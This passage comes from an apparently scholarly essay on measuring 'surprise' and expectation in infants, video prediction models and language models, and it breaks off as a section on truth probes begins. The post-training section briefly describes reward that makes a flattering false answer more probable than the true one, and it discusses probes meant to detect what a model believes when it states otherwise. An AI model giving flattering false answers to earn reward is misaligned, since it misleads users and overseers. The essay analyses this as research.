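A second measure can help if it responds differently to the rival causes. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, counted how often six-month-olds turned to look at their parent. Twenty infants first watched a hand repeatedly place the same toy, a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen, which then came down to reveal it. In the test, half saw the hand hide the other toy, which then appeared as expected. The rest saw the hand hide the familiar toy, but the screen came down to reveal the other one.

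Infants' looking time rose both when a toy was covertly switched and when a new toy was openly introduced. Looks at the parent rose from an average of 0.38 to 1.88 after the covert switch, but did not rise significantly after the open introduction. Dunn and Bremner concluded that social looking specifically measures a violated expectation, while looking time also responds to novelty.

Infants in the switch group may instead have turned to their parent because an unfamiliar toy suddenly appeared. They were seeing the second toy for the first time when the screen came down, while infants in the novelty group had just seen it in the hand. Showing it to both groups beforehand would help to test this explanation. The difference also appeared only in the first test trial, and two infants may be missing from that comparison. The reported averages of 0.38 and 1.88 are possible with whole-number scores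 from eight infants, but not from ten.

Pupils widen in response to unexpected events as well as changes in light. Eye-trackers record their size many times a second, so researchers can see how soon after an event the response begins. In one study that Margoni and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds watched a person sitting behind a screen. The screen then came down to reveal no object. The infants' pupils widened more if the person had been pointing excitedly behind the screen than if she had sat quietly. The infants may have expected to see an object, or the excitement itself may have affected their pupils.

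A crossed design could separate the effects of excitement and expectation by including trials in which the screen came down to reveal an object. Pupils should widen after pointing whether or not there is an object if only excitement matters, but the effect of pointing should be larger when there is nothing there if the infants' expectations matter. Jackson and Sirois used a crossed design to study pupil dilation in 2009 for a similar reason.

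### When looking time and gaze disagree

Two measures of the same infants can also conflict. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a disc and emerged beside one of two toys. After eight trials, the toys swapped places. Nineteen infants then looked longer when the fish went to the other toy than when it went to the same toy in its new position, as if they had expected it to keep its goal.

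Their eye movements before the fish emerged did not show the same expectation. On the first test trial, only six infants looked in advance towards the old toy's new position. Nine looked towards the place where the fish had emerged before, and the other nine did not look ahead. Comparing 19 with six therefore exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts those last nine infants as having failed.

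In a second experiment, which did not measure looking times, Daum and colleagues tested several age groups. Predictions based on the toy's identity rose from 25% at nine months to 58% at three years, but were only 59% in adults. Adults can surely understand that a fish might be after a particular toy, so the absence of a predictive look is weak evidence that an infant lacks the idea. Looking ahead may depend more on learned locations, and looking afterwards more on what the fish approached.

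### Whether to abandon the method

Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that psychologists should stop using the method. He first objects to the linking hypothesis. Like Aslin, he points out that long looks have many causes besides surprise, and adds that people can know something without being surprised when it fails to hold. Dunn and Bremner's looking-time result supports him, as does the evidence that infants look longest at moderately predictable events. But the objection applies to other measures too. Paulus recommends eye-tracking as less speculative, yet adults' predictive gaze missed an obvious goal in about four out of ten trials.

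He also objects that infants do not show the supposed knowledge in ordinary behaviour, and that older children sometimes fail when they have to search or answer questions. The best reply is a study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, who let 11-month-olds handle objects that had apparently broken a physical rule. Infants who had seen an object pass through a wall were more likely to bang it, while those who had seen one float were more likely to drop it. A preference for familiar or lively displays would not predict such different actions. This is good evidence about solidity and gravity, but it does not support claims that infants understand false beliefs or social dominance.

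Stahl and Kibbe cite these experiments in *Great expectations*, their reply to Paulus. They argue that looking time agrees with many other measures, that results are consistent across tasks, and that leading theories of learning depend on prediction errors. The last point makes it likely that infants detect such errors, but not that looking time measures them.

Agreement between measures is persuasive only when they don't share a confound. Stahl and Kibbe cite a study that found brain activity associated with error detection when infants saw wrong answers in Wynn's addition and subtraction task. The wrong answer may also have been the familiar display, so familiarity could explain both the brain response and the looking times. The researchers also analysed only infants who looked longer at the wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how closely the two measures agree in infants generally.

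Stahl and Kibbe point out that replications can fail because changes to a procedure undermine it, and that a few failures do not discredit every study that uses the method. They are right that ManyBabies 3 and 4 do not refute experiments on floating boxes. But the ManyBabies results weaken Stahl and Kibbe's argument from the size and consistency of the literature, because dozens of published studies had also seemed to support rule learning.

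Margoni and colleagues defend the method with more conditions, holding that a difference in looking is never enough without closely matched controls. In one experiment, nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave two items to one puppet than when she gave one to each of two puppets. The difference disappeared when the puppets were inanimate, so it is unlikely that the infants simply liked lopsided displays. It also disappeared when she only uncovered items that were already there, so the infants did not simply expect the puppets to have equal amounts.

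They also distinguish predicting an event from looking ahead to it. An infant may expect the fish to follow its toy but wait to see what happens. The adult results in Daum and colleagues' experiment make this plausible, but the same explanation could excuse any failure to anticipate. Paulus, like Allen and Bickhard, objects to explaining away negative results. Researchers can address this objection by first showing that children look ahead in a comparable task. The pilot studies for ManyBabies 2 included such a check, and toddlers anticipated actions from an agent's goal, so a general failure to look ahead can't explain the project's negative result.

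## Prediction error in video models

The violation-of-expectation method transfers most literally to AI models that predict video. Researchers show a model matched videos of a possible and an impossible event, and treat the video with the larger prediction error as the more surprising. But "surprise" here just means the size of an error, and a model can make large errors for reasons unrelated to physics.

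### Early tests

In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that kept a set of hidden variables describing the scene. Before each frame, the network assigned probabilities to the possible values of these variables, and it revised them after receiving the frame. The researchers defined surprise as the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the information gain. One of their five tests adapted the rotating-screen experiment. A plank fell onto an object and either came to rest on it or ended up flat on the floor, as if the object had vanished.

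A network might make a larger revision because flat planks are unusual. To prevent this, Piloto and co-workers included training videos in which the plank fell flat on an empty floor or beside the object. They also tested the reverse violation, in which the plank fell on an empty floor but ended up propped on an object that had not been there. Each ending was therefore possible in one pair of videos and impossible in the other.

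When a separate network learned each concept, average surprise across 8,000 video pairs per concept was higher for the impossible videos in all five tests. When one network learned all five concepts, the difference disappeared for containment, the principle that an object stays inside a container that moves. The training videos closely resembled the test videos, so the results don't show that a network would form these expectations from everyday scenes.

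Later researchers mostly replaced the divergence with likelihood or error. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, explain that one group used the negative log-likelihood of each frame and that Piloto's group switched to squared error in 2022. The two measures are equivalent, apart from a constant, if the model treats its errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread. Unlike the divergence, neither measures information gain. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also found that their models learned many of the rules infants learn, but in a different order.

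### How V-JEPA works

Much of the recent research uses V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. V-JEPA predicts representations of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. Each representation is a list of numbers that describes a small patch. During training, a program hides large blocks of a clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into representations, and a predictor uses these to predict the representations of the hidden parts. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the full clip to produce the target representations, and training reduces the difference between these and the predictions. Because the targets are learned, the encoder can leave out fine detail that can't be predicted from the rest of the clip.

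To test a trained model, researchers stop all learning and give the encoder a few frames as context. The predictor then predicts the representation of the frames that follow, and the target encoder computes their actual representation. The error at time t is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

error(t) = Σ |predicted − actual|

The researchers move the context forward by a frame or two and repeat the calculation until the end of the video. Averaging the errors gives the video's total score, E. For each matched pair, the surprise score is:

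S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

The pair counts as correct if S is above zero, however small the difference. A model that guessed would be correct for 50% of pairs.

V-JEPA makes a single prediction with no measure of confidence. If a ball could emerge from either side of a screen, the error may be large whichever side it comes from. A large error can therefore mean that the model predicted something else, or that it had no good basis for any prediction. Subtracting E(possible) removes error caused by difficulties that both videos share, but not error caused by difficulties specific to one outcome.

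### Results on three benchmarks

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos. The largest model identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys and 66% from GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and in 62% from InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes.

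For comparison, the researchers ran 20 untrained networks with the same structure but random settings. These networks cannot have learned any physics, so if they consistently beat 50%, the cause must be a low-level difference between the videos or a choice in the analysis. The table gives accuracy for a smaller V-JEPA model, averaged over five training runs, on the properties where it did significantly better than the untrained networks.

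| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity of motion | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity of motion | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
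| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better on constant colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The rotating-screen experiment depends on solidity as well as permanence, so these results give little reason to think V-JEPA would pass a version of it.

The InfLevel failures may be due to limited memory. In those tests, an earlier clip shows whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time. Garrido and co-workers relabelled the videos as if every cup were intact. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did the untrained networks'. In the gravity test, an object dropped into an intact cup stays there, while in the impossible video it falls through and bounces on the table. The bouncing is harder to predict, whether or not a model has learned anything about cups. Critics of infant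 research had raised a similar problem with events that contain more movement, and the untrained networks' results confirmed it here.

The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked the language models which video in each pair was impossible. All three models scored only slightly above the untrained networks. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 supports the researchers' view that predicting learned representations helps, although VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different data. The language models were answering a question, so their results don't show what measuring their internal predictions would have shown.

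Versions of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of unique video, replayed many times, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Their results are good evidence that a network can pass IntPhys without such knowledge, but they do not show how infants acquire the same expectations.

### IntPhys 2

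*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Like the original IntPhys, it has four videos for each scene. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick in the way, and the ball either carries straight on or changes direction. Carrying straight on is possible only if the path is clear, and changing direction is possible only if the brick is there. Because of this crossed design, a model whose errors depended only on the ball's movement would get one pair right and the other wrong, and score 50%.

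V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the model, scored 57.5% on the 506 main pairs. The original V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.8%, and Nvidia's Cosmos scored 49.4%. On the original IntPhys, V-JEPA scored 98%, V-JEPA 2 87% and Cosmos 85%. People scored 96% on IntPhys 2, even though they had to judge each video separately, which is harder than comparing two.

Most of the models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. Bordes and colleagues warn that taking the best result inflates accuracy when scores are noisy. With 506 pairs, the standard error of a guessing model's score is about 2.2 percentage points. The best of 12 independent guessing runs would average about 53.6%, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. The actual runs used the same videos, so the inflation was probably smaller. On a separate set of 172 pairs, with only one run per model, V-JEPA 2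 got 97 right, or 56.4%. A guessing model would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

These low scores might reflect limited memory. In one simple scene, V-JEPA's error rose when a ball came into view and sped up. In the impossible videos, it did not rise further when the ball failed to reappear. The relevant information was almost 200 frames back, which Bordes and co-workers suggest was too far for the model to use. An infant who had forgotten a hidden toy would also fail to react to its absence, whatever she believed about hidden objects in general.

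In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether more childlike training would help. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models, including a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials, scored between 52% and 54%. These differences are too small to show which kind of training is better.

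Su and co-workers also found that the errors for possible and impossible videos rose and fell almost identically over time, so slight fluctuations could determine which had the higher average. They suggest that models may need to learn from movement and action as well as sight. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and 472 hours is far less than a child sees in two years.

### Where in the video the error arises

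A whole-video average includes errors from parts of the scene where nothing impossible happens. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated a separate S for the place and time of the violation. They marked the start of the violation as the first frame where the relevant object looked different in the two videos. From then on, they marked every patch where the object's outlines differed. The localized score uses only the errors in those patches.

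They compared the two scores on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of videos that Piloto's group released in 2022. The model was a V-JEPA network early in its training on video from children's head cameras.

| | Localized score correct | Localized score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole-video score correct** | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| **Whole-video score wrong** | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 29%. In one pair, S was 0.069 at the violation but −0.017 over the whole video. In another, it was −0.032 at the violation but 0.0007 over the whole video. The second pair would count as a success on an ordinary benchmark, even though the error at the violation was larger for the possible video.

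Averaging error over a whole frame can reverse a result. Suppose the violation covers ten of the frame's 196 patches, and the impossible video's error is 0.07 higher in those ten and 0.02 lower in the other 186. The average difference is then (10 × 0.07 − 186 × 0.02) ÷ 196, or about −0.015. Errors in the background can differ even if its pixels are identical in both videos, because V-JEPA calculates each patch's representation from the whole clip. For the same reason, a difference outside the marked patches may still be a response to the violation.

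A correct overall score can therefore come from the wrong part of the scene. The 150 pairs don't show how often this happens in a model that does well, because this model was right on only 66 by the whole-video score and 71 by the localized score, both below half. Results from other models are more informative. On continuity, the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues had trained fell from about 80% by the whole-video score to 54% by the localized one, while a much larger V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73%. The localized scores make the smaller model's apparent success look doubtful and the larger model's more convincing.

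Agreement between the scores is not evidence of learning. It was about 89% before training, fell to 59% and returned to 89% by the end, when accuracy on these videos was still close to 50%. Xu and Cai also report that "confidence" at the violation grew during training. They define confidence as the average of S over pairs that both scores got right, so it is positive by definition and is weak evidence that the model was improving.

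Localizing the error does not remove the effect of movement. In one pair of IntPhys videos, three of the models had larger errors for the possible video than for the impossible one at the violation. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because an object moved there in the possible video but was absent from the impossible one, though they have not tested this explanation. If they are right, the localized score could make the problem worse by focusing on the patches where the movement occurs.

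### What matched videos control for

Some controls are easier to achieve with matched videos than in infant experiments. A simulator can make two videos identical until the violation, and researchers can show a model thousands of pairs. The model doesn't get tired, and the order of the videos makes no difference because it has stopped learning. It also doesn't go through habituation trials, which could make one event more familiar. Researchers can also test untrained networks as a control, which has no equivalent in infant research.

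But matching does not make both outcomes equally easy to predict. Suppose that a moving ball adds three units to the error and a violation adds two. If the ball wrongly vanishes, only the possible video contains it, so S is 2 − 3 = −1. If it wrongly appears, S is 2 + 3 = 5. The model gets one of the two pairs right. A model that did not respond to the violation would have scores of −3 and 3, and would also get one right. If the effects add together, the average of S differs between the models, at two for the first and zero for the second. Researchers who report only the percentage of correct pairs lose this information.

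This reasoning also strengthens V-JEPA's result on the original IntPhys, because movement alone cannot produce a score of 98% in a crossed design. Garrido and colleagues also found that the average of S was reliably above zero for all three properties. InfLevel's relabelled gravity videos lacked the control for movement that a crossed design provides.

A model may make a large error because an event is unfamiliar, having rarely appeared in its training videos, rather than because it is impossible. Piloto and colleagues guarded against this by including the impossible endings in physically possible training videos, but researchers who train on millions of ordinary videos usually have no equivalent check. They could test events that are possible but unusual. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports larger errors when an object suddenly jumps to a new place than when nothing unusual happens, but any abrupt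 change might have that effect. It is more useful to compare the jumps with the sudden colour changes included in the same experiments.

An event may also have an explanation that the video doesn't show. In *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a ball rolls behind a wall and either comes out on the far side or bounces back. Both are possible, since there could be a block behind the wall. A model that understood this should find both outcomes equally surprising and score about 50%, the same as a model that understood nothing. To tell these two kinds of model apart, *X-VoE* also includes videos in which the wall then lifts to show what was behind it. One prediction model scored close to 50% in both versions, which suggests that it did not account for a hidden block.

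### Choices in the analysis

How researchers combine the errors from a video can change the result. Garrido and colleagues compared the average error with the maximum. On IntPhys's private test videos, a smaller V-JEPA model got 2% of continuity pairs wrong using the average and 24% using the maximum. The maximum worked better when they compared videos that were not matched. For object permanence, the largest model's error was higher for a possible video than for an impossible one 19% of the time using the maximum and 38% using the average. This makes sense because the average includes the general difficulty of the scene, which cancels out only if the videos are matched. Still, a researcher who tried both and reported only the better one would make a model look more capable than it is.

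The number of context frames also affects accuracy. Garrido and colleagues chose the number that gave the highest accuracy for each property in GRASP and InfLevel, and did the same for the untrained networks. When they used two frames throughout, V-JEPA's accuracy fell only slightly, so this choice does not explain its success. The choice matters more on IntPhys 2, where a model's score is within a few percentage points of chance.

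The choice of what to compare can matter most. Cosmos predicts a compressed code for each future frame, which it can turn back into pixels. When Bordes and colleagues tested it on the original IntPhys videos, its accuracy was no better than chance if they compared its predictions with the videos pixel by pixel, but about 85% if they compared the codes. Researchers can limit their freedom in making such choices by settling them on separate videos before the main test, and IntPhys 2 includes a small set for that purpose.

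## Surprisal in language models

Researchers have to choose how to measure a video model's prediction error, but a language model's surprisal follows directly from its probabilities. However, these are probabilities of wordings rather than facts, so they also depend on how people usually phrase things, which words the text has already used and, in a chatbot, which answers its developers rewarded.

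### From tokens to sentences

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it:

surprisal of sentence = Σ −log₂ P(token | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 2, 1 and 3 bits. The total is 6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/64 for the whole string.

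A sentence's total surprisal means little by itself, because length and rare words both increase it. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one respect. One pair that Hu and Frank used was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". If the first has lower surprisal, the model may expect a singular noun after "that", or "chair" may be more common than "chairs". Researchers need many pairs with different nouns to tell which explanation is right.

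### When the true answer is the rarer word

Suppose a model reads: "Ana takes her keys out of the drawer and puts them in the credenza. The keys are in the". The correct ending is "credenza", but "drawer" is a much more common word. The table gives invented surprisals for both endings without the story and after each of two versions of the story.

| Text before the ending | "credenza" | "drawer" |
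|---|---|---|
| No story, only "The keys are in the" | 12 bits | 4 bits |
| Ana moves the keys from the drawer to the credenza | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Ana moves the keys from the credenza to the drawer | 6 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the true ending has a probability of 1/32 and the false one 1/8. A researcher who took the more probable ending as what the model believed would conclude that the model had misunderstood the story.

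The usual correction is to subtract each word's surprisal without the story from its surprisal with the story. The first story lowers the surprisal of "credenza" by 7 bits and of "drawer" by 1, so the corrected score favours the true ending. The second story lowers them by 6 and 3 bits, so the corrected score favours "credenza" again, which is now wrong. The correction removes the effect of a word's general rarity, but not the boost that a rare word gets from merely being mentioned. Uncorrected surprisal favours "drawer" after both stories and corrected surprisal favours "credenza" after both, so either method would score 50%.

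Comparing the two stories works better. When the keys end up in the credenza instead of the drawer, "credenza" becomes 1 bit less surprising and "drawer" 2 bits more. Both stories mention both words, so their rarity cancels out, and the combined 3-bit shift shows that the model distinguishes the stories. The model may still not be tracking where the keys are, because the true location is also the last one mentioned in each story, and a model that favoured the most recent place would shift in the same direction. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to vary the order in which the stories mention the locations.

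Some researchers average surprisal over tokens instead of adding it, so that endings with more tokens are not at a disadvantage. If "credenza" is split into two tokens, its average in the middle row is 2.5 bits, compared with 3 bits for "drawer". The true ending, "credenza", then has the lower average, but only because of how the text was split.

Different wordings of the same answer can also compete for probability, a problem that Ari Holtzman and co-workers called surface form competition in 2021. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the cat being on the sofa, split equally between "sofa" and "couch", and 40% to "armchair". If a test offers only "sofa" and "armchair", the model will seem to favour the armchair. Holtzman's group proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability in a neutral context, which is the same as subtracting a baseline surprisal. This cancels the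 competition if "couch" takes the same share of the answer's probability in both contexts. If the story has already used the word "couch", its share will be larger there and the correction will be too small.

### Repetition in the context

Infants may look longer at an event because they have seen it before. For a language model, the equivalent of a familiar event is text that has already appeared in its context. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded each token's probability. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off.

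Repetition alone can greatly lower surprisal. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" without any question. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, so its surprisal fell from about 5 bits to nearly zero. Strings of random tokens also became highly probable when repeated in the larger models they tested. A random string isn't a claim, so a fall in its surprisal cannot mean that the model has come to believe it. They traced the effect to ordinary text. In Wikipedia articles, the more often a word has already appeared, the more likely it is to appear again, and a model trained on such text learns this pattern.

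Repetition can also outweigh source credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, organisation or event, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. Models generally favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. Repetition alone adds no evidence, so the reversal looks more like copying than a judgement about which claim is true.

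However, models do more than copy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the false claim and its source the same and changed only the source's stated accuracy record. Models followed the claim more often when the record was better. The amount of repetition was constant, so it cannot explain the difference.

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for it in four small models acting as social media users. Each model was shown five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised truth ratings by about one point in Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B, and had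 no significant effect in GPT-5-nano.

To check whether repetition raised every kind of rating, Bouleimen and colleagues also asked the models to rate importance, interest and sentiment. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. Gemma's truth ratings rose most, and the researchers concluded that it showed a genuine illusory truth effect. That conclusion is less certain, because Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by 0.6 and 0.7 points, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on another. The models had also commented on or reshared posts before rating them, so the higher ratings may have come from consistency with those earlier responses. The ratings are self-reports, and the experiment did not measure whether repetition also made the statements more probable as text.

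### The impossible and the improbable

If surprisal reflected what a model takes to be possible, impossible events should have higher surprisal than unusual ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...". The typical ending is "doctor". "Patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, while "medication" and "stamp" are impossible. Of these four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence.

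Across 35 models without post-training, accuracy was high when the possible ending was also typical. But when the choice was between an unrelated possible ending and a related impossible one, as with "guest" and "medication", every model performed at or below chance. The researchers also tested the Pythia family, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The table shows how often that model gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

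| Possible ending | Against a related impossible ending ("medication") | Against an unrelated impossible ending ("stamp") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and related ("doctor") | 92% | 100% |
| Unusual but related ("patient") | 74% | 95% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | 29% | 74% |

The two 74% figures come from the fairest tests of possibility, because either both endings are related to the context or neither is. The model does better than chance in those cases, so its probabilities carry some information about what is possible. But relatedness affects them more, and accuracy falls to 29% when only the impossible ending is related to the context. More parameters did not help with that comparison, since the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, scored 30%.

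Word frequency also affected accuracy after the researchers controlled for relatedness and typicality. All their impossible sentences described an inanimate thing doing something only a living thing can do, and stronger models have appeared since. The result still shows that a high score on ordinary pairs can come largely from relatedness.

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reached a more favourable result with a different comparison. It used 70 sets of phrases with probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings, such as "baking a cake inside" an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. In five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, surprisal averaged over tokens rose across the four categories in that order, after allowing for how common each ending was. Frequency could not explain the high surprisal of the inconceivable endings, because these were the most common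 of the four as phrases. A model that only counted strings of words in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories.

The two studies are compatible, because the averages can be in the right order even when many individual pairs are reversed. Hu and colleagues did not try to make relatedness favour the impossible ending. In their study, people gave impossible and inconceivable events equally low likelihood ratings, close to zero, but the models' surprisal differed between them. Surprisal therefore depends on something besides the likelihood of the event, perhaps how well the words fit together. There is no fixed level of surprisal above which a model treats an event as impossible.

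### False beliefs in 41 models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the story and keeping the possible endings the same. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this with 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". In the matching true-belief version, he is there when she moves it.

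The study used 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for", which location was mentioned first, and which was mentioned last. Every passage mentioned each location twice so that repetition would not favor either one. The researchers calculated the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the original location and that of the new one. A model that is sensitive to what David knows should have higher log odds when he did not see the move.

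After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) showed this sensitivity. The best models gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages, the average model did so in 56.4%, and people chose it 82.7% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity can differ for the same reason as in the example with Ana's keys. A model that always assigns "fridge" a higher probability than "garage" will be right in only half the passages, even if the gap between the two probabilities shrinks whenever David has missed the move.

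The 34% figure partly reflects the size of the models in the sample. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. All seven larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive, though none was more accurate than the best of the original 41. The study left out the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show what current systems can do. Its comparison with people is more informative. What a character knew changed people's answers more than it changed any of the 41 models' probabilities, and it still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for those probabilities.

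Both people and models also leaned towards the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the human effect was about as large as the average model's. This makes sense, since people often say that someone "thinks" something when they doubt it. This bias favours the right answer in false-belief passages but the wrong one in true-belief passages. If a test contained only false-belief passages ending in "thinks", researchers could therefore credit models with following David's knowledge when they might only be responding to the verb.

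Even the sensitive models may not represent David's belief. They could have learned that people in stories look for things where they last saw them, which could also explain what 15-month-olds expect. The design rules out word frequency, order of mention and the verb as explanations, but it doesn't rule out this one.

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turned tasks for infants and children into multiple-choice questions, including one based on the 15-month-olds' false-belief task. Two small models, trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text suited to children, got 9 and 10 of 11 questions right on the infant task, but only 7 each on a standard false-belief task for older children. Both tasks used written questions with the same scoring, so this difference is not comparable to the finding that infants seem to succeed earlier when they don't have to answer questions. The scores are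 also unstable because each task had only 11 questions. For example, on a test of causal structure, the model trained on less text got 9 right and the other got 2.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared two ways of testing language models, which were asking them questions about language and directly measuring the probabilities they assign. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as establishing that the two methods are not equivalent. A model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but choose the ungrammatical one when asked which is more grammatical. To answer, it has to interpret the question, compare the two sentences and produce "1" or "2" in the right format. These are task demands, like the reaching that Piaget's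 test required of infants.

Hu and Frank asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, none of which had undergone post-training. One task was to predict the last word of a passage. The researchers either measured the word's probability directly or first asked, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" Direct measurement generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. In one model tested at ten stages of training, direct measurement also revealed the ability earlier.

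A wrong answer from a model, especially a small one, is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Measuring probabilities directly has a special advantage in tests of word prediction, because the probability of the next word is what they test. But in a test of whether a model knows where David thinks the wine is, the probability of "garage" is only another indirect measure.

More recent results don't always favour probabilities over questions. Trott and colleagues rewrote their passages as questions for 21 models trained to follow instructions. These models averaged 62% with questions and 59.4% with sentence completion, although the best ones did no better with questions. Completing a sentence may be slightly unnatural for a model trained to answer questions.

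The methods can also give opposite results. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the sources the models favoured when two tables conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's preference was in the same direction but significantly stronger when asked. In 38, a significant preference reversed. Task demands do not easily explain a clear preference for the opposite answer. The models may have been repeating common opinions about credibility that had little effect on how they used the information.

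### What post-training changes

Before post-training, a model gives high probability to what people tend to write, including their mistakes. In one common method of post-training, developers reward some responses but penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If this training worked perfectly, the new probabilities would follow a simple rule:

new P(response) ∝ original P(response) × e^(reward ÷ β)

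Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a blunt, true answer a probability of 60% and a flattering, false one 20%. If the reward makes the second factor six times larger for the flattering answer, the ratio changes from 60:20 to 60:120. The false answer was about 1.6 bits more surprising than the true one and is now 1 bit less surprising. The model has learned which answer earns more reward, but it has not necessarily lost any information about the fact.

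Rewards for accuracy can have the opposite effect and bring a model's probabilities closer to the truth. A researcher who doesn't know what was rewarded cannot tell from the final probabilities which of these happened. Comparing the model with its version from before post-training can show how each answer's probability changed. But this comparison does not give a pure measure of belief, because the original probabilities still reflect what people write.

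In the false-belief study, training to follow instructions made no significant difference to accuracy once Trott and colleagues accounted for model size and the amount of training text. This is mildly reassuring, but developers have little reason to reward "garage" over "fridge". Post-training is more likely to change the probabilities of claims that developers care about, such as a model's statements about its own intentions. Researchers could test those claims in stories or documents where the model is not answering as an assistant, but post-training may have changed the probabilities there too.

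## Probes for truth and belief

Post-training can change a model's output probabilities without removing the information behind them. Researchers use probes to look for that information in the model's activations rather than its output. They have built truth probes hoping to learn what a model takes to be true even when it states something else. These probes often score well on statements like those in their training data, but many fail when truth no longer correlates with some other feature, such as whether an answer follows instructions.

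### How researchers build a probe

Researchers start with statements that they can label with confidence, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" (true) and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" (false). They run each statement through the language model and record the activation h at one layer and one token. A linear probe turns h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

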